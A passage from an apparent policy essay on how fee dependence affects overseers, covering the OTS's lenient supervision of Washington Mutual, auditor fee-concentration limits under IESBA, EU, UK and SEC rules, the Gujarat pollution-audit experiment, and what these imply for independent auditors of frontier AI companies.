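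Losing Washington Mutual would have saved the OTS little. The examination that began in September 2007 took 31,273 staff hours, about a year's work for 16 people. Even at $200 an hour, including overheads, that comes to around $6 million. The rest of the bank's fees, $26 million or more, helped pay for staff and offices that the OTS would still have had if the bank had left.

### What the examiners found

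In 2005, Washington Mutual's managers decided to move from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages into riskier and more profitable loans. Many of these loans went to borrowers with poor credit, and many allowed the borrower to pay less than the interest due, so the debt grew. The bank let borrowers state their income without proof on about 73% of the loans with flexible payments.

OTS examiners noticed the problems. From 2003 to 2008 they issued 545 findings to the bank and repeatedly criticized its underwriting, the process of deciding who can afford a loan. The overall rating in the table runs from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest.

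| Examination | Examiners' view of home-loan underwriting | Overall rating | Enforcement over lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Less than satisfactory | 2 | None |
| 2005 | Still less than satisfactory, in a market that might be hiding the risk | 2 | None |
| 2006 and 2007 | Better overall, but less than satisfactory for borrowers with poor credit | 2 | None |
| 2008 | Managers had not controlled a risk they had known about for some time | 3 in February, 4 in September | Two informal agreements |

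A rating of 2 means a bank is fundamentally sound and its managers are able and willing to fix any moderate weaknesses. The inspectors general found it hard to understand how the OTS could keep giving that rating while reporting the same failings. Between 2005 and 2007, as the examiners repeated their criticisms, the bank issued almost $618 billion in home loans.

Staff pay is a good example of how little the criticisms achieved. In 2004 the OTS found that the bank's bonuses for loan officers did not reward loan quality, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), from a Senate hearing on the case. The bank promised to redesign the bonuses, and the agency closed the matter. A year later examiners found that the bank had changed nothing, and they asked again. In 2008 the bank found widespread fraud at one of its most productive loan offices, and its own staff blamed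 pay that put speed ahead of quality.

The OTS was fairly good at discovering and reporting problems, the two parts of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality. But a regulator also has to make the bank change, and the OTS failed to do that. A study that counted only the problems the agency found would have missed its leniency.

### What enforcement followed

The OTS could have fined the bank or issued a cease-and-desist order, but it took no action over the bank's lending until the bank had losses. In February 2008 it lowered the bank's rating to 3 and asked the directors to pass a resolution promising improvements. Washington Mutual's own regulatory relations officer drafted the resolution. Two of the agency's regional managers objected that it required no specific corrections and that the bank had broken earlier promises. Their regional director approved it anyway.

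The second agreement, a memorandum of understanding, was more detailed. It set deadlines for correcting every finding and required a plan for raising capital. But the OTS had first told the bank's chief executive about it in June, and he pressed for delay. At the bank's request, the agency also removed a requirement that a consultant review how well the directors were overseeing the business. Both sides signed on 7 September, 18 days before the OTS closed the bank. Levin called this the agency's first formal enforcement action against the bank, but the inspectors general classed it as informal and thought the OTS should have taken formal action in 2006 or 2007. They conceded that nobody can know whether that would have saved the bank.

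The OTS did use its formal powers against Washington Mutual, its largest payer, over other matters. In 2007 it issued a cease-and-desist order over weak controls on money laundering, and the bank also faced a fine for breaking flood insurance rules. The bank's fees therefore did not protect it from all formal sanctions. Fear of losing those fees could still explain why the OTS took formal action on these matters but not on the bank's lending, because fixing these problems would probably have cost the bank far less than giving up its most profitable loans.

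### "My largest constituent"

In 2007 the agency's director, John Reich, told his staff that Washington Mutual's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, wanted to have lunch with him. "He's my largest constituent," Reich wrote. It was an odd word for a regulator to use, and Levin took the remark as a sign that the OTS had forgotten it worked for the public. But Reich didn't mention fees, and he might have said the same about Washington Mutual, the country's biggest thrift, even if Congress had paid the agency's whole budget.

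A 2005 email from the OTS's lead examiner at the bank helps explain why the agency didn't act. He told his superiors that it had been hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" the bank because it hadn't yet lost much money. Examiners gave the inspectors general the same explanation for the bank's high ratings. Yet under the agency's own guidance, profitable loans were not enough to show that a bank with a high exposure to credit risk was safe.

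### The dispute with the deposit insurer

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a bank fails, so it had a strong interest in Washington Mutual's condition. It later estimated that liquidating the bank would have cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty its insurance fund. But under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC needed the OTS's permission to send extra examiners, and had to show that the bank posed a heightened risk or was getting materially worse. The inspectors general called the logic circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

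The OTS interpreted the agreement strictly. It refused the FDIC's request to join the 2006 examination, then about two months later let one FDIC examiner work at the bank while the OTS team was there. In 2007 it wouldn't let the FDIC look at the bank's home-loan files, although the FDIC suspected that OTS examiners hadn't reviewed them properly.

In 2008 the two agencies disagreed about the rating. By May the FDIC thought that Washington Mutual needed another $5 billion in capital, and it later favored a rating of 4. The OTS kept its rating at 3 until 18 September, a week before the bank failed. Levin said the OTS had at times acted like the bank's guard dog.

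A desire to protect the bank's fees would explain this resistance, but so would a desire to protect the OTS's authority from another agency, which a regulator could have however it is funded. The OTS told the FDIC that its own examiners already covered the areas in question and that it would share their results. Its staff seem to have taken the requests as an insult to their competence.

### The agency's defense

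In its written reply to the inspectors general, the OTS pointed out that Washington Mutual's failure had cost the insurance fund nothing, since JPMorgan Chase bought the bank. It accepted their one recommendation to it, that it track for itself whether banks corrected their failings, and said it had introduced a system for this in 2007. To track its findings at Washington Mutual from 2003 to 2008, however, it relied largely on the bank's own records.

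In its reply, the OTS also admitted that it hadn't fully used the new system for Washington Mutual, "for a variety of reasons", and that it knew of no other thrift for which that was true. Washington Mutual paid the agency more than any other institution did. It was also the largest and most complicated bank the agency supervised, which could explain the exception without any favoritism.

A better defense of the agency is that it increased the time it spent examining Washington Mutual from 17,825 hours in 2003 to more than 31,000 in 2007. It doesn't seem to have been trying to avoid bad news, but the extra hours make its lack of action harder to excuse.

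On the rating, OTS officials believed the bank had enough capital after its parent company put in another $2 billion in July 2008. They also thought the FDIC's $5 billion estimate came from a model with faulty assumptions. The bank met its capital requirements until the day it closed. By then it was running out of cash because depositors had withdrawn more than $16 billion in about ten days. But the inspectors general thought losses on its loans would soon have used up the capital.

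### Would a less dependent agency have acted?

The FDIC is a useful comparison because it had no fees from Washington Mutual to protect for most of this period. The law barred it from charging highly rated banks while its insurance fund was full enough, so Washington Mutual paid it nothing from 2003 to 2006, and credits covered all the bank's premiums for 2007. The FDIC also stood to lose billions if the bank failed. Yet it didn't challenge the OTS's rating of 2 in any of those years. Its examiners agreed that the rating was right while borrowers were repaying their loans, and said nobody could have predicted how suddenly the market would collapse.

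This is strong evidence that the high ratings can be explained without fee dependence, but it is weaker evidence about enforcement. The FDIC's confidential assessment of the risk to its fund worsened in 2004 and again in mid-2007, while the OTS's rating stayed the same. The FDIC might also have objected sooner if it had seen the loan files. A poor forecast can't explain why the OTS accepted repeated broken promises about failings its examiners had already found.

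IndyMac, another thrift overseen by the OTS, failed in July 2008. It had about a tenth of Washington Mutual's assets, so if its fees were in proportion, it supplied only 1% or 2% of the agency's revenue. Yet the OTS rated both thrifts a 2 until shortly before they failed. After reviewing other failed thrifts, the Treasury's inspector general also recommended that the agency take formal action sooner. If the OTS had been lenient with Washington Mutual mainly because of its share of the fees, it should have been noticeably tougher on the others.

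The agency's general approach to supervision fits these facts better. When the federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on risky mortgages in October 2006, the other agencies told their banks to comply promptly, but the OTS gave all its thrifts more time. Ron Cathcart, a former chief risk officer at Washington Mutual, testified that the OTS was more light-handed than the regulators he was used to. That approach could have grown out of dependence on the industry's money. If so, the share of funding that came from the whole industry, which was close to 100%, would matter more than the 12% to 15% that came from one bank.

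### Banks that can choose their regulator

A bank's charter, the license under which it operates, determines which agency regulates it, so a bank can sometimes leave an agency by switching charters. In 2007 Countrywide moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to the OTS. JPMorgan Chase's main bank also switched from a national to a state charter and later switched back.

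Washington Mutual had used the same freedom. Its parent company owned a second bank that the State of Washington and the FDIC supervised. At the start of 2005 it merged that bank into the one the OTS supervised, which ended the state's examinations and reduced the FDIC's part in supervising the group. The OTS therefore knew from experience that its largest fee payer could escape an agency's supervision by reorganizing.

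Under the break-even formula, with the earlier figures of a 10% chance of exposure and a loss of half the other income, leniency toward a payer that supplies 15% of revenue becomes cheaper than a tough finding if that finding raises the chance of the payer leaving by more than about 28 percentage points. Nothing in the inspectors general's account suggests that Washington Mutual threatened to change charter, so a belief that the risk was that large would have to come from the agency's own fears.

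Competition for charters could also make an agency lenient with every bank, since a reputation for tolerance may attract new fee-paying banks as well as keep existing ones. That would explain the treatment of IndyMac. But the University of Missouri's *Banks can choose their own regulators* describes a study of 600 banks founded between 1992 and 1998, many of which chose the strictest regulator available. Karen Schnatterly, one of the researchers, suggests that banks that seem less risky may expect little scrutiny even from a strict agency and want the good reputation that comes with being regulated by one.

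Levin himself said only that the bank's fees "may be" part of the reason the agency was reluctant to act. The case shows that a regulator can find serious failings at its largest payer for years without forcing it to correct them, but a single case can't establish how much of the leniency the fees caused.

### State and federal supervisors of the same banks

Banks choose their charters, so if a state agency's banks get better ratings than the FDIC's, the agency may be lenient or may just have better banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing state and federal ratings of the same banks. Under a 1994 law and the rules that followed it, state and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so neither examiner should systematically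 see the same bank at a worse time.

Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the score for management, which depends most on judgment. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits and held more capital, which suggests that the tougher supervisors made them admit losses and prepare for more. Some banks also began to tidy up their accounts as a federal examination approached, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

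States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones also had more bank failures, and a bank whose state ratings were unusually generous was more likely to get into serious trouble later. The state agencies may simply have delayed reporting the banks' problems.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the cause. Local unemployment had the largest effect, which suggests that state supervisors hesitated to crack down on banks when their state's economy was weak. Agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no evidence that supervisors were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

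Earlier accounts of the research put more weight on capture by the industry. The abstract of a working-paper version by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) lists it among the partial explanations. According to a 2012 summary, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the researchers said that state agencies may cater to their banks because they rely on the fees. The 2013 version instead gives the local economy as a main reason, so the twofold gap isn't proof that fees cause leniency.

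The study is still the best evidence that a supervisor's own circumstances affect how it applies a rule, because state and federal agencies examined the same banks under the same rating system. But the agencies differ in funding, staff and the area they answer to, so a study of payer concentration would need to compare banks within one state. Suppose one bank supplies 20% of a state agency's fees and another supplies 1%. If the gap between state and federal ratings is much wider for the first bank, the agency's dependence on its fees might be the reason. But that bank probably also employs more people and lends more in the state, so concern for the local economy could also explain the wider gap.

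### Using the fee schedule as a test

In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Kisin and Manela (2014) directly study the link between bank regulators' funding and their incentives. Their study was still a working paper when *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* cited a 2017 version, whereas a leading economics journal published the comparison of state and federal supervisors in 2014.

Fee schedules can help separate the effect of a bank's fees from the effect of its size. Suppose an agency charges $100 a year for each $1 million of a bank's assets up to $10 billion, and $50 for each $1 million above that. A bank with $10 billion pays $1 million a year. If it grows to $12 billion, it pays $1.1 million, rather than the $1.2 million it would pay if the first rate applied to all its assets. Its fees start to grow more slowly at $10 billion, without any sudden change in its importance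 to the local economy. If leniency also starts to increase more slowly with size at that point, the fees are a likely cause. The test fails if other rules also change at $10 billion, so researchers need a threshold that matters only for fees.

### What happened when the agency closed

Congress abolished the OTS in 2011 and transferred most of its thrifts to the OCC. In *The death of a regulator*, Granja and Leuz used this change to study strict supervision. They found that the former OTS banks came under stricter supervision, which supports the view that the OTS had been too soft.

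Washington Mutual had failed almost three years before the OCC replaced the OTS. The banks affected by the change had each supplied a smaller share of the OTS's income than Washington Mutual had, so the agency's leniency can't have been only a favor to one dominant payer. The OCC also gets most of its income from fees paid by the banks it supervises, so an agency funded mainly by industry can still be stricter than the one it replaces.

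Granja and Leuz found that the former OTS banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%, although banks sometimes warn that strict supervision will stop them lending. The increase was concentrated among banks with plenty of capital and those that the change in supervision affected most. A shift away from mortgages after the crisis explained only part of the increase.

### A regulator with very few payers

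The European Commission supervises the largest online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run these platforms pay an annual fee to cover the estimated cost of supervision. The Commission divides the cost according to the number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. A company with a net income of €60 billion would pay at most €30 million.

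The formula puts most of the bill on companies with several huge and profitable services, such as Google's owner Alphabet and Facebook's owner Meta. The cap can concentrate the bill further. Suppose supervision costs €50 million and three companies have 200 million, 200 million and 100 million users. They would pay €20 million, €20 million and €10 million. If the second company made a loss, its cap would be zero and the other two would cover its part. With no change in its users or conduct, the first company would then pay €33 million, and its share would rise from 40% to 67%.

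Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set those fees, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court didn't reject the fee itself, and it left the decisions in force temporarily so that the Commission could adopt the method in the right kind of act.

A share of 67% would be alarming for a private evaluator, but these companies' threat to leave is much weaker. They can't choose another supervisor, and they would have to give up most of their European users to escape the fee. If one did leave, the Commission could divide the cost among the others up to their caps, and it could also draw on the rest of the EU budget. Suing over the fee is a more realistic way to put pressure on the Commission. A company can sue whether or not the Commission has been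 lenient, so the threat is useful only if officials believe a softer decision would persuade the company to drop its case.

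## Legal limits on one payer's share of revenue

Rules for auditors and rating agencies set legal limits on the largest-payer share. When one client supplies more than a set percentage of an overseer's income, usually 10% or 15%, the overseer must disclose this, have its work checked or give up the client. Lab A's 45% would exceed all of these limits. But there is little evidence for these percentages, and an auditor with five clients paying equal fees would exceed the 15% limit with each of them, since each would supply 20% of its income.

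### The international accountants' code

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that accountancy bodies adopt for their members. One such body, ACCA, reproduces the 2025 edition in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). The code's strictest limit applies when total fees from one public-interest entity, such as a listed company, bank or insurer, exceed 15% of the audit firm's total fees.

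Suppose a client first exceeds 15% in 2026 and stays there. The firm must tell the client's board or audit committee that year. In 2027, the second consecutive year, it must consider whether a review by an outside accountant before it issues its opinion would reduce the threat to an acceptable level. If so, it must arrange the review; otherwise it must resign, because IESBA's staff accept no other safeguard at that level of dependence (*Revised Fee-related Provisions of the Code*, 2022). The firm must also disclose publicly that it depends on the client, and the year this began, unless the client has already done so. The firm must stop being the client's auditor after its opinion on the 2030 accounts, because 2030 is the fifth consecutive year above 15%.

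An audit firm can stay past the five-year limit only if there is a compelling public-interest reason and a regulator or professional body agrees. The code gives a shortage of other suitable firms as a possible reason. If the firm stays, an outside accountant must review every later audit before the firm issues its opinion. A second firm that audits the client jointly can take the place of the outside reviewer, but this doesn't lift the five-year limit.

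The numerator includes fees for every service, fees from the client's related entities and payments in kind, so Lab A's advice fees, its subsidiary's fees and its computing credits would all count.

For clients that aren't public-interest entities, the code sets the threshold at 30% and requires the firm to consider an outside review only in the fifth consecutive year above it. That review can take place after the firm issues its opinion, and the firm never has to drop the client because of the percentage alone. The code also covers clients that provide a large share of one office's or partner's revenue, but it sets no percentage for either. In those cases the reviewer can come from elsewhere in the same firm, because IESBA's staff reason that other partners may have less interest in that office's income.

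### Limits in Europe, Britain and the United States

Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) also sets a 15% threshold for auditors of public-interest entities, but it applies only after one client's fees exceed that share of the auditor's total fees for three consecutive years. The auditor must then tell the client's audit committee and discuss the threat to the auditor's independence. The committee considers whether another auditor should review the work. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for two more years at most.

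That gives an important decision to a committee of the company that pays the fees. A committee that wants a strict audit has good reason to take the warning seriously, but one that sides with the managers could keep a lenient auditor for the full two years. The client has less control over IESBA's exception, which needs the agreement of a regulator or professional body.

The same article restricts how much other work an auditor can sell to a client. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, after three consecutive years of such work, fees for permitted non-audit services can't exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those years. If Enron's audit fee had been $25 million every year, this rule would have capped Andersen's other fees, which were $27 million, at $17.5 million. The rule reduces what an auditor can gain from a client but doesn't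 limit the client's share of the auditor's revenue.

Britain has kept a version of the EU rule, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets lower limits in its ethical standard. If a public-interest or listed client and its subsidiaries regularly provide between 5% and 10% of a firm's annual fee income, the firm must tell its ethics partner and the client's board, and discuss with them whether it needs safeguards, according to ICAEW's *Fee dependency limits*, a guide from an English accountancy body. Above 10%, the firm must not act for the client, according to aCOWtancy's *Audit Fee Dependency Ethics*, a set of notes for accountancy students. Under the limits in these notes, a firm must disclose its dependence on an unlisted client and arrange an outside review at 10%, and must stop acting for the client at 15%.

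Where partners don't share profits across the whole firm, the British standard compares the client's fees with the income of only the part of the firm that determines the lead partner's profit share. This comes closer than the other rules to measuring how much the client matters financially to the people who write the findings.

The US limit for rating agencies is simpler and stricter. Rule 17g-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars a registered agency from issuing or maintaining a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in its last financial year. Net revenue includes payments for every service, minus rebates. Telling the client's board or hiring a reviewer doesn't lift the ban. The rule makes it hard to start an agency, since the first client supplies all of its revenue. The SEC has given some small agencies temporary exemptions.

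| Rule | Client's share that triggers it | Period | Who must be told | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IESBA, public-interest clients | Over 15% of the firm's fees | Two years running | Client's board from the first year, public from the second | Outside review, then exit after five years |
| IESBA, other clients | Over 30% of the firm's fees | Five years running | No specific duty | Outside review |
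| EU, public-interest clients | Over 15% of the auditor's fees | Three years running | Client's audit committee | Possible outside review, then exit within two years |
| UK, public-interest and listed clients | Over 5% of annual fee income | Regularly | Ethics partner and client's board | Safeguards if needed, exit above 10% |
| UK, unlisted clients | Over 10% of annual fee income | Expected to recur | Ethics partner and client's board | Outside review, exit above 15% |
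| US, rating agencies | At least 10% of net revenue | Last financial year | No specific duty | No rating for that client |

### Limits for charities and the United Nations

American tax law treats a charity more favorably if it has broad public support. Under the main test, a charity must normally get at least one-third of its support from the public, measured over five years. A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, while government grants generally count in full.

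This rule still lets a charity get most of its money from one donor. For example, a charity might receive $50 million over five years, with $30 million from one donor and $100,000 from each of 200 others. The large donor's gifts count as only $1 million of public support, while the small gifts count in full. Public support is therefore $21 million, or 42% of the total, so the charity passes even though one donor supplies 60% of its money. It could still pass if one donor supplied almost 69%.

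A charity with five equal private donors would fail the one-third test, because each donor would count for only 2% of its support, or 10% in total. It might still qualify under a more flexible test that requires at least 10%. For an overseer, five equal payers are much safer than one that supplies 60% of revenue. The charity test can't replace a limit on the largest payer, because it measures whether an organization has many supporters.

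Its five-year total is worth copying, because a donor can't escape it by moving a gift from one year to the next.

The United Nations caps each member's share of its regular budget at 22%. The formula would otherwise charge the United States more than that, so other countries cover the difference. An overseer that sets compulsory fees could use a similar cap, but a private auditor can't make its other clients pay more whenever one client's share of its revenue grows too large. A large payer also keeps considerable power under the cap, because the United States can still strain the UN's finances by paying late or withholding money.

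### Where the percentages come from

When IESBA last revised its fee rules, it kept the 15% limit because it knew of no specific evidence that the limit needed to be reconsidered. IESBA's *Basis for Conclusions* (2021) doesn't cite a study showing that auditors become lenient at 15%. According to the same document, the board's research provided no empirical evidence of what the 30% limit should be. Some commenters on the draft thought 30% was too high because it could suggest that any dependence below that level was acceptable. Others wanted no fixed figure.

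IESBA answered that firms must assess and address the threat even when their dependence is below the limit. It chose a looser rule for these clients because the public has less at stake in their accounts and because new firms need time to grow.

IESBA based the five-year exit rule on an argument rather than data. It thought dependence eventually becomes so persistent that no safeguard can reduce the threat enough. Several critics replied that if an outside review works in the second year, it should also work in the sixth. They have a point if the reviewer can see everything the auditor saw, but a reviewer mainly sees what the audit team recorded and may miss questions the team has stopped asking after years of dependence. IESBA also noted that five years matched rules already in force elsewhere, including the EU's.

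Some critics also feared that the exit rule would force companies to change auditors. IESBA replied that a firm might be able to keep the audit by selling the client fewer other services. That option doesn't help a firm whose audit fee from the client alone exceeds 15% of its total fees.

No evidence supports a particular number, so 15% is best understood as a convention. For a payer with an 80% chance of leaving, the break-even formula gives a 15% limit only if concealment has about a 28% chance of exposure and exposure would cost the overseer half its other income. A convention can still be useful, because a partner who wants to sell more consulting to a large client may be able to argue that the firm's independence is safe, but can't argue that 17% is within the limit.

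### How to stay under a fixed limit

A client that supplies 14.9% of a firm's fees for ten years never triggers the international rule, which sets the limit at 15%. Researchers could look for signs that firms manage fees to stay below the limit by counting the clients just below and just above it. If many clients were at 14% and hardly any at 16%, the limit would probably be the reason. That wouldn't prove abuse, because a firm might stay below 15% by turning down extra consulting work, which is what the rule is meant to encourage.

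Timing offers another way around the rule. If a client's share alternates between 20% and 14%, it averages 17% but never exceeds 15% for two consecutive years, so neither the review nor the exit rule would apply. A limit on the average over several years would cover this client, but it would respond more slowly to a fast-growing payer. An overseer could apply both limits.

A firm can also reduce a client's share of its revenue by increasing its total revenue. If a client pays $2 million to a firm with $10 million in fees, its share is 20%. Merging with another firm of the same size cuts the share to 10%, even if the same team still does the audit and would lose its work if the client left. Enron supplied about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have stayed under every limit based on the whole firm's revenue.

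Alternatively, the firm can move work to an affiliate. Many audit firms belong to networks of legally separate firms that share a name. The ACCA rulebook tests a client's fees against the income of the firm that signs the audit, and IESBA explains that "firm" excludes the rest of the network. If half of the $2 million in the example paid for consulting and another firm in the network took over that work, the auditor would receive $1 million from the client out of a total income of $9 million, and the client's share would fall from 20% to 11%.

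The code partly makes up for this by requiring disclosure of the fees that network firms charge a public-interest client. A reader could then notice that the fees had moved, even though the 15% test would no longer detect it. The outside reviewer can also come from the same network, which is a weakness if the reviewer's firm hopes to win work from the client.

An owner can also split payments among several companies so that each stays below the limit. The 2024 revision of the British standard added a restriction on fees from entities with a single controlling party (Buttery, 2024, *FRC publishes Revised Ethical Standard 2024*). The revision took effect on 15 December 2024.

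An auditor may also depend on an outside party that refers many clients to it and could send them elsewhere, which checking for common ownership wouldn't reveal. In its international code, IESBA advises firms to consider how much of their income comes from all the clients that party has referred. An AI evaluator could calculate this share if one cloud company or investor sent it most of its customers.

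### Can AI auditors meet these limits?

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors of the most advanced AI companies avoid material dependence on any one client. It defines revenue as material when people could reasonably see it as a threat to the auditor's independence. According to the paper, auditors are unlikely to be able to keep each client below 10% or 15% of their revenue because there are so few such companies, so a higher limit may be necessary. The paper also mentions AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

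The difficulty comes mostly from having few clients. An auditor whose only clients are five AI companies paying equal fees gets 20% of its revenue from each. Under the international code's rule for public-interest clients, it would have to consider outside reviews of all five audits in the second year. Unless a regulator made an exception, it would have to resign from all five after the fifth year, leaving it with no revenue.

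The auditor can't solve this by dividing its fees differently, because the largest of five clients always supplies at least 20% of its revenue. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. AI companies also differ in size. If the five paid $8 million, $5 million, $3 million, $2 million and $2 million, the largest would supply 40%.

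More competition among auditors would make payer concentration worse. If a second auditor took over two of the five equal clients, the first would get a third of its revenue from each of its three remaining clients, and the second would get half from each of its two. A country can have both many AI auditors and low payer concentration only if the auditors find other income.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests serving other AI companies or doing work other than audits. To bring each of the five $4 million clients down to 15% of revenue, the auditor would need about $6.7 million from other payers. To bring each down to 10%, it would need $20 million from other payers, which would double its revenue. The added income would make the auditor less dependent only if it could keep the staff who audit frontier companies employed.

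Outside work can also create new conflicts of interest. The same paper recommends a strict separation between auditing and consulting, and Krishnan and Hossain found more signs of leniency among auditors that earned a larger share of their fees from non-audit services. An auditor shouldn't try to reduce its largest payer's share of revenue by selling advice to the companies it audits, because that would increase the share of revenue it gets from those companies.

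A rule for AI auditors would also work better if it measured a client's payments as a share of total revenue. The international code measures them as a share of fees, which makes sense for accounting firms but not for nonprofits partly funded by grants. If an evaluator received $19 million in independent grants and charged one lab $1 million, that lab would supply all of its fees but only 5% of its revenue. Read literally, the 15% rule would eventually require the evaluator to drop the lab, even though losing it would do little financial harm. Total revenue is the better denominator only if the evaluator could spend the grants on the staff who test the lab's models.

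*Frontier AI Auditing* is right that a strict 10% or 15% ban would be impractical. But the code's 30% limit is a poor model, because IESBA justified it partly by the public's smaller stake in the clients it covers, which is hardly true of companies building the most powerful AI systems. A better rule would impose only duties that an auditor with five clients can carry out. It could require public disclosure above 10%, an outside review above 15%, and a reduction in dependence only at a higher level, such as 25%.

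Five equal clients would each provide 20% of the auditor's revenue, which is below the 25% limit. If each paid $4 million and one doubled its payments to $8 million, that client's share would rise to 33%. The auditor would then have to respond, for example by finding more income elsewhere or giving some of the client's work to another auditor. The 25% limit would be as much a convention as 15%, so a regulator should be ready to lower it as the number of independent payers grows.

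## Separating payment from the choice of overseer

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can require a firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the firm pays for the review whether it or the regulator picks the expert. When the regulator picks, the firm still funds all the work but can't give the job to a friendlier expert.

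The largest-payer share doesn't capture this difference, because it measures how much money a payer supplies, not the payer's control over that money. An observer should also record four other facts about the largest payer's money, as the table does for two invented evaluators.

| | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payer's share of revenue | 60% | 15% |
| Who sets the fee | A formula in the law | The lab and the evaluator, by negotiation |
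| Who can stop the payments | The legislature | The lab, with a month's notice |
| Who picks the evaluator | A public agency | The lab |
| Who renews the contract | The agency, every three years | The lab, every year |

Evaluator X's largest payer provides 60% of its money and Evaluator Y's provides 15%, so X looks four times as dependent by share alone. But suppose a harsh report has a 1% chance of costing X its largest payer's money and an 80% chance of costing Y its largest payer's money. If the risks of concealment are the same as in the first break-even example, the break-even share is 83% for X and 5.9% for Y. Honest reports are therefore the cheaper choice for X, whose share is below break-even, but not for Y, whose share is above it.

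### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, in which some plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

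The existing system already had two safeguards: an audit firm couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms for false reports. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

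The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they chose at random:

1. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
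4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were above the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without looking too good.

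Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limits at a plant under the new system. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the program.

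About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, and the legal limit is 30. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly.

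Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst cases. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. The average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

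### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditors. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so every plant under the new system got all of them.

The changes also depend on one another. If the plants could still choose, a flat fee from a pool wouldn't stop them from picking the most lenient auditor. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and skip the work, or accept a side payment from the plant. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit, random assignment wouldn't produce a proper one.

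Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the start, before the accuracy bonus existed, so the bonus can't explain the whole effect. The pollution they reported then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, but in the second year every plant with the other three changes also had the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump.

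The false reports probably didn't depend on any one plant providing a large share of its auditor's revenue. In 2009, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study and 340 plants filed reports, or about eight plants per firm. A firm with eight equal clients would get 12.5% of its revenue from each, which is below the 15% limit in the international accountants' code. But plants could shop around, so a reputation for leniency could win an auditor business from all of them. A cap on the largest client's share of revenue would have done little to reduce that incentive.

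Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that the colleges might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI company. The experiment didn't test whether an industry could influence a pool it funded, because the researchers raised the study's money.

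### The fee that supports the American audit regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates bad audits and sets fines. It relies on compulsory payments from industry. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay it an "accounting support fee", and those that don't face legal action.

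Audit firms' clients, which the PCAOB doesn't oversee, pay most of the fee. An audit firm that receives a bad inspection therefore can't punish the PCAOB by withholding the money. A client might take its auditor's side, but it must pay the fee regardless of what the inspectors find. The payers could reduce the PCAOB's income only by persuading Congress or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB.

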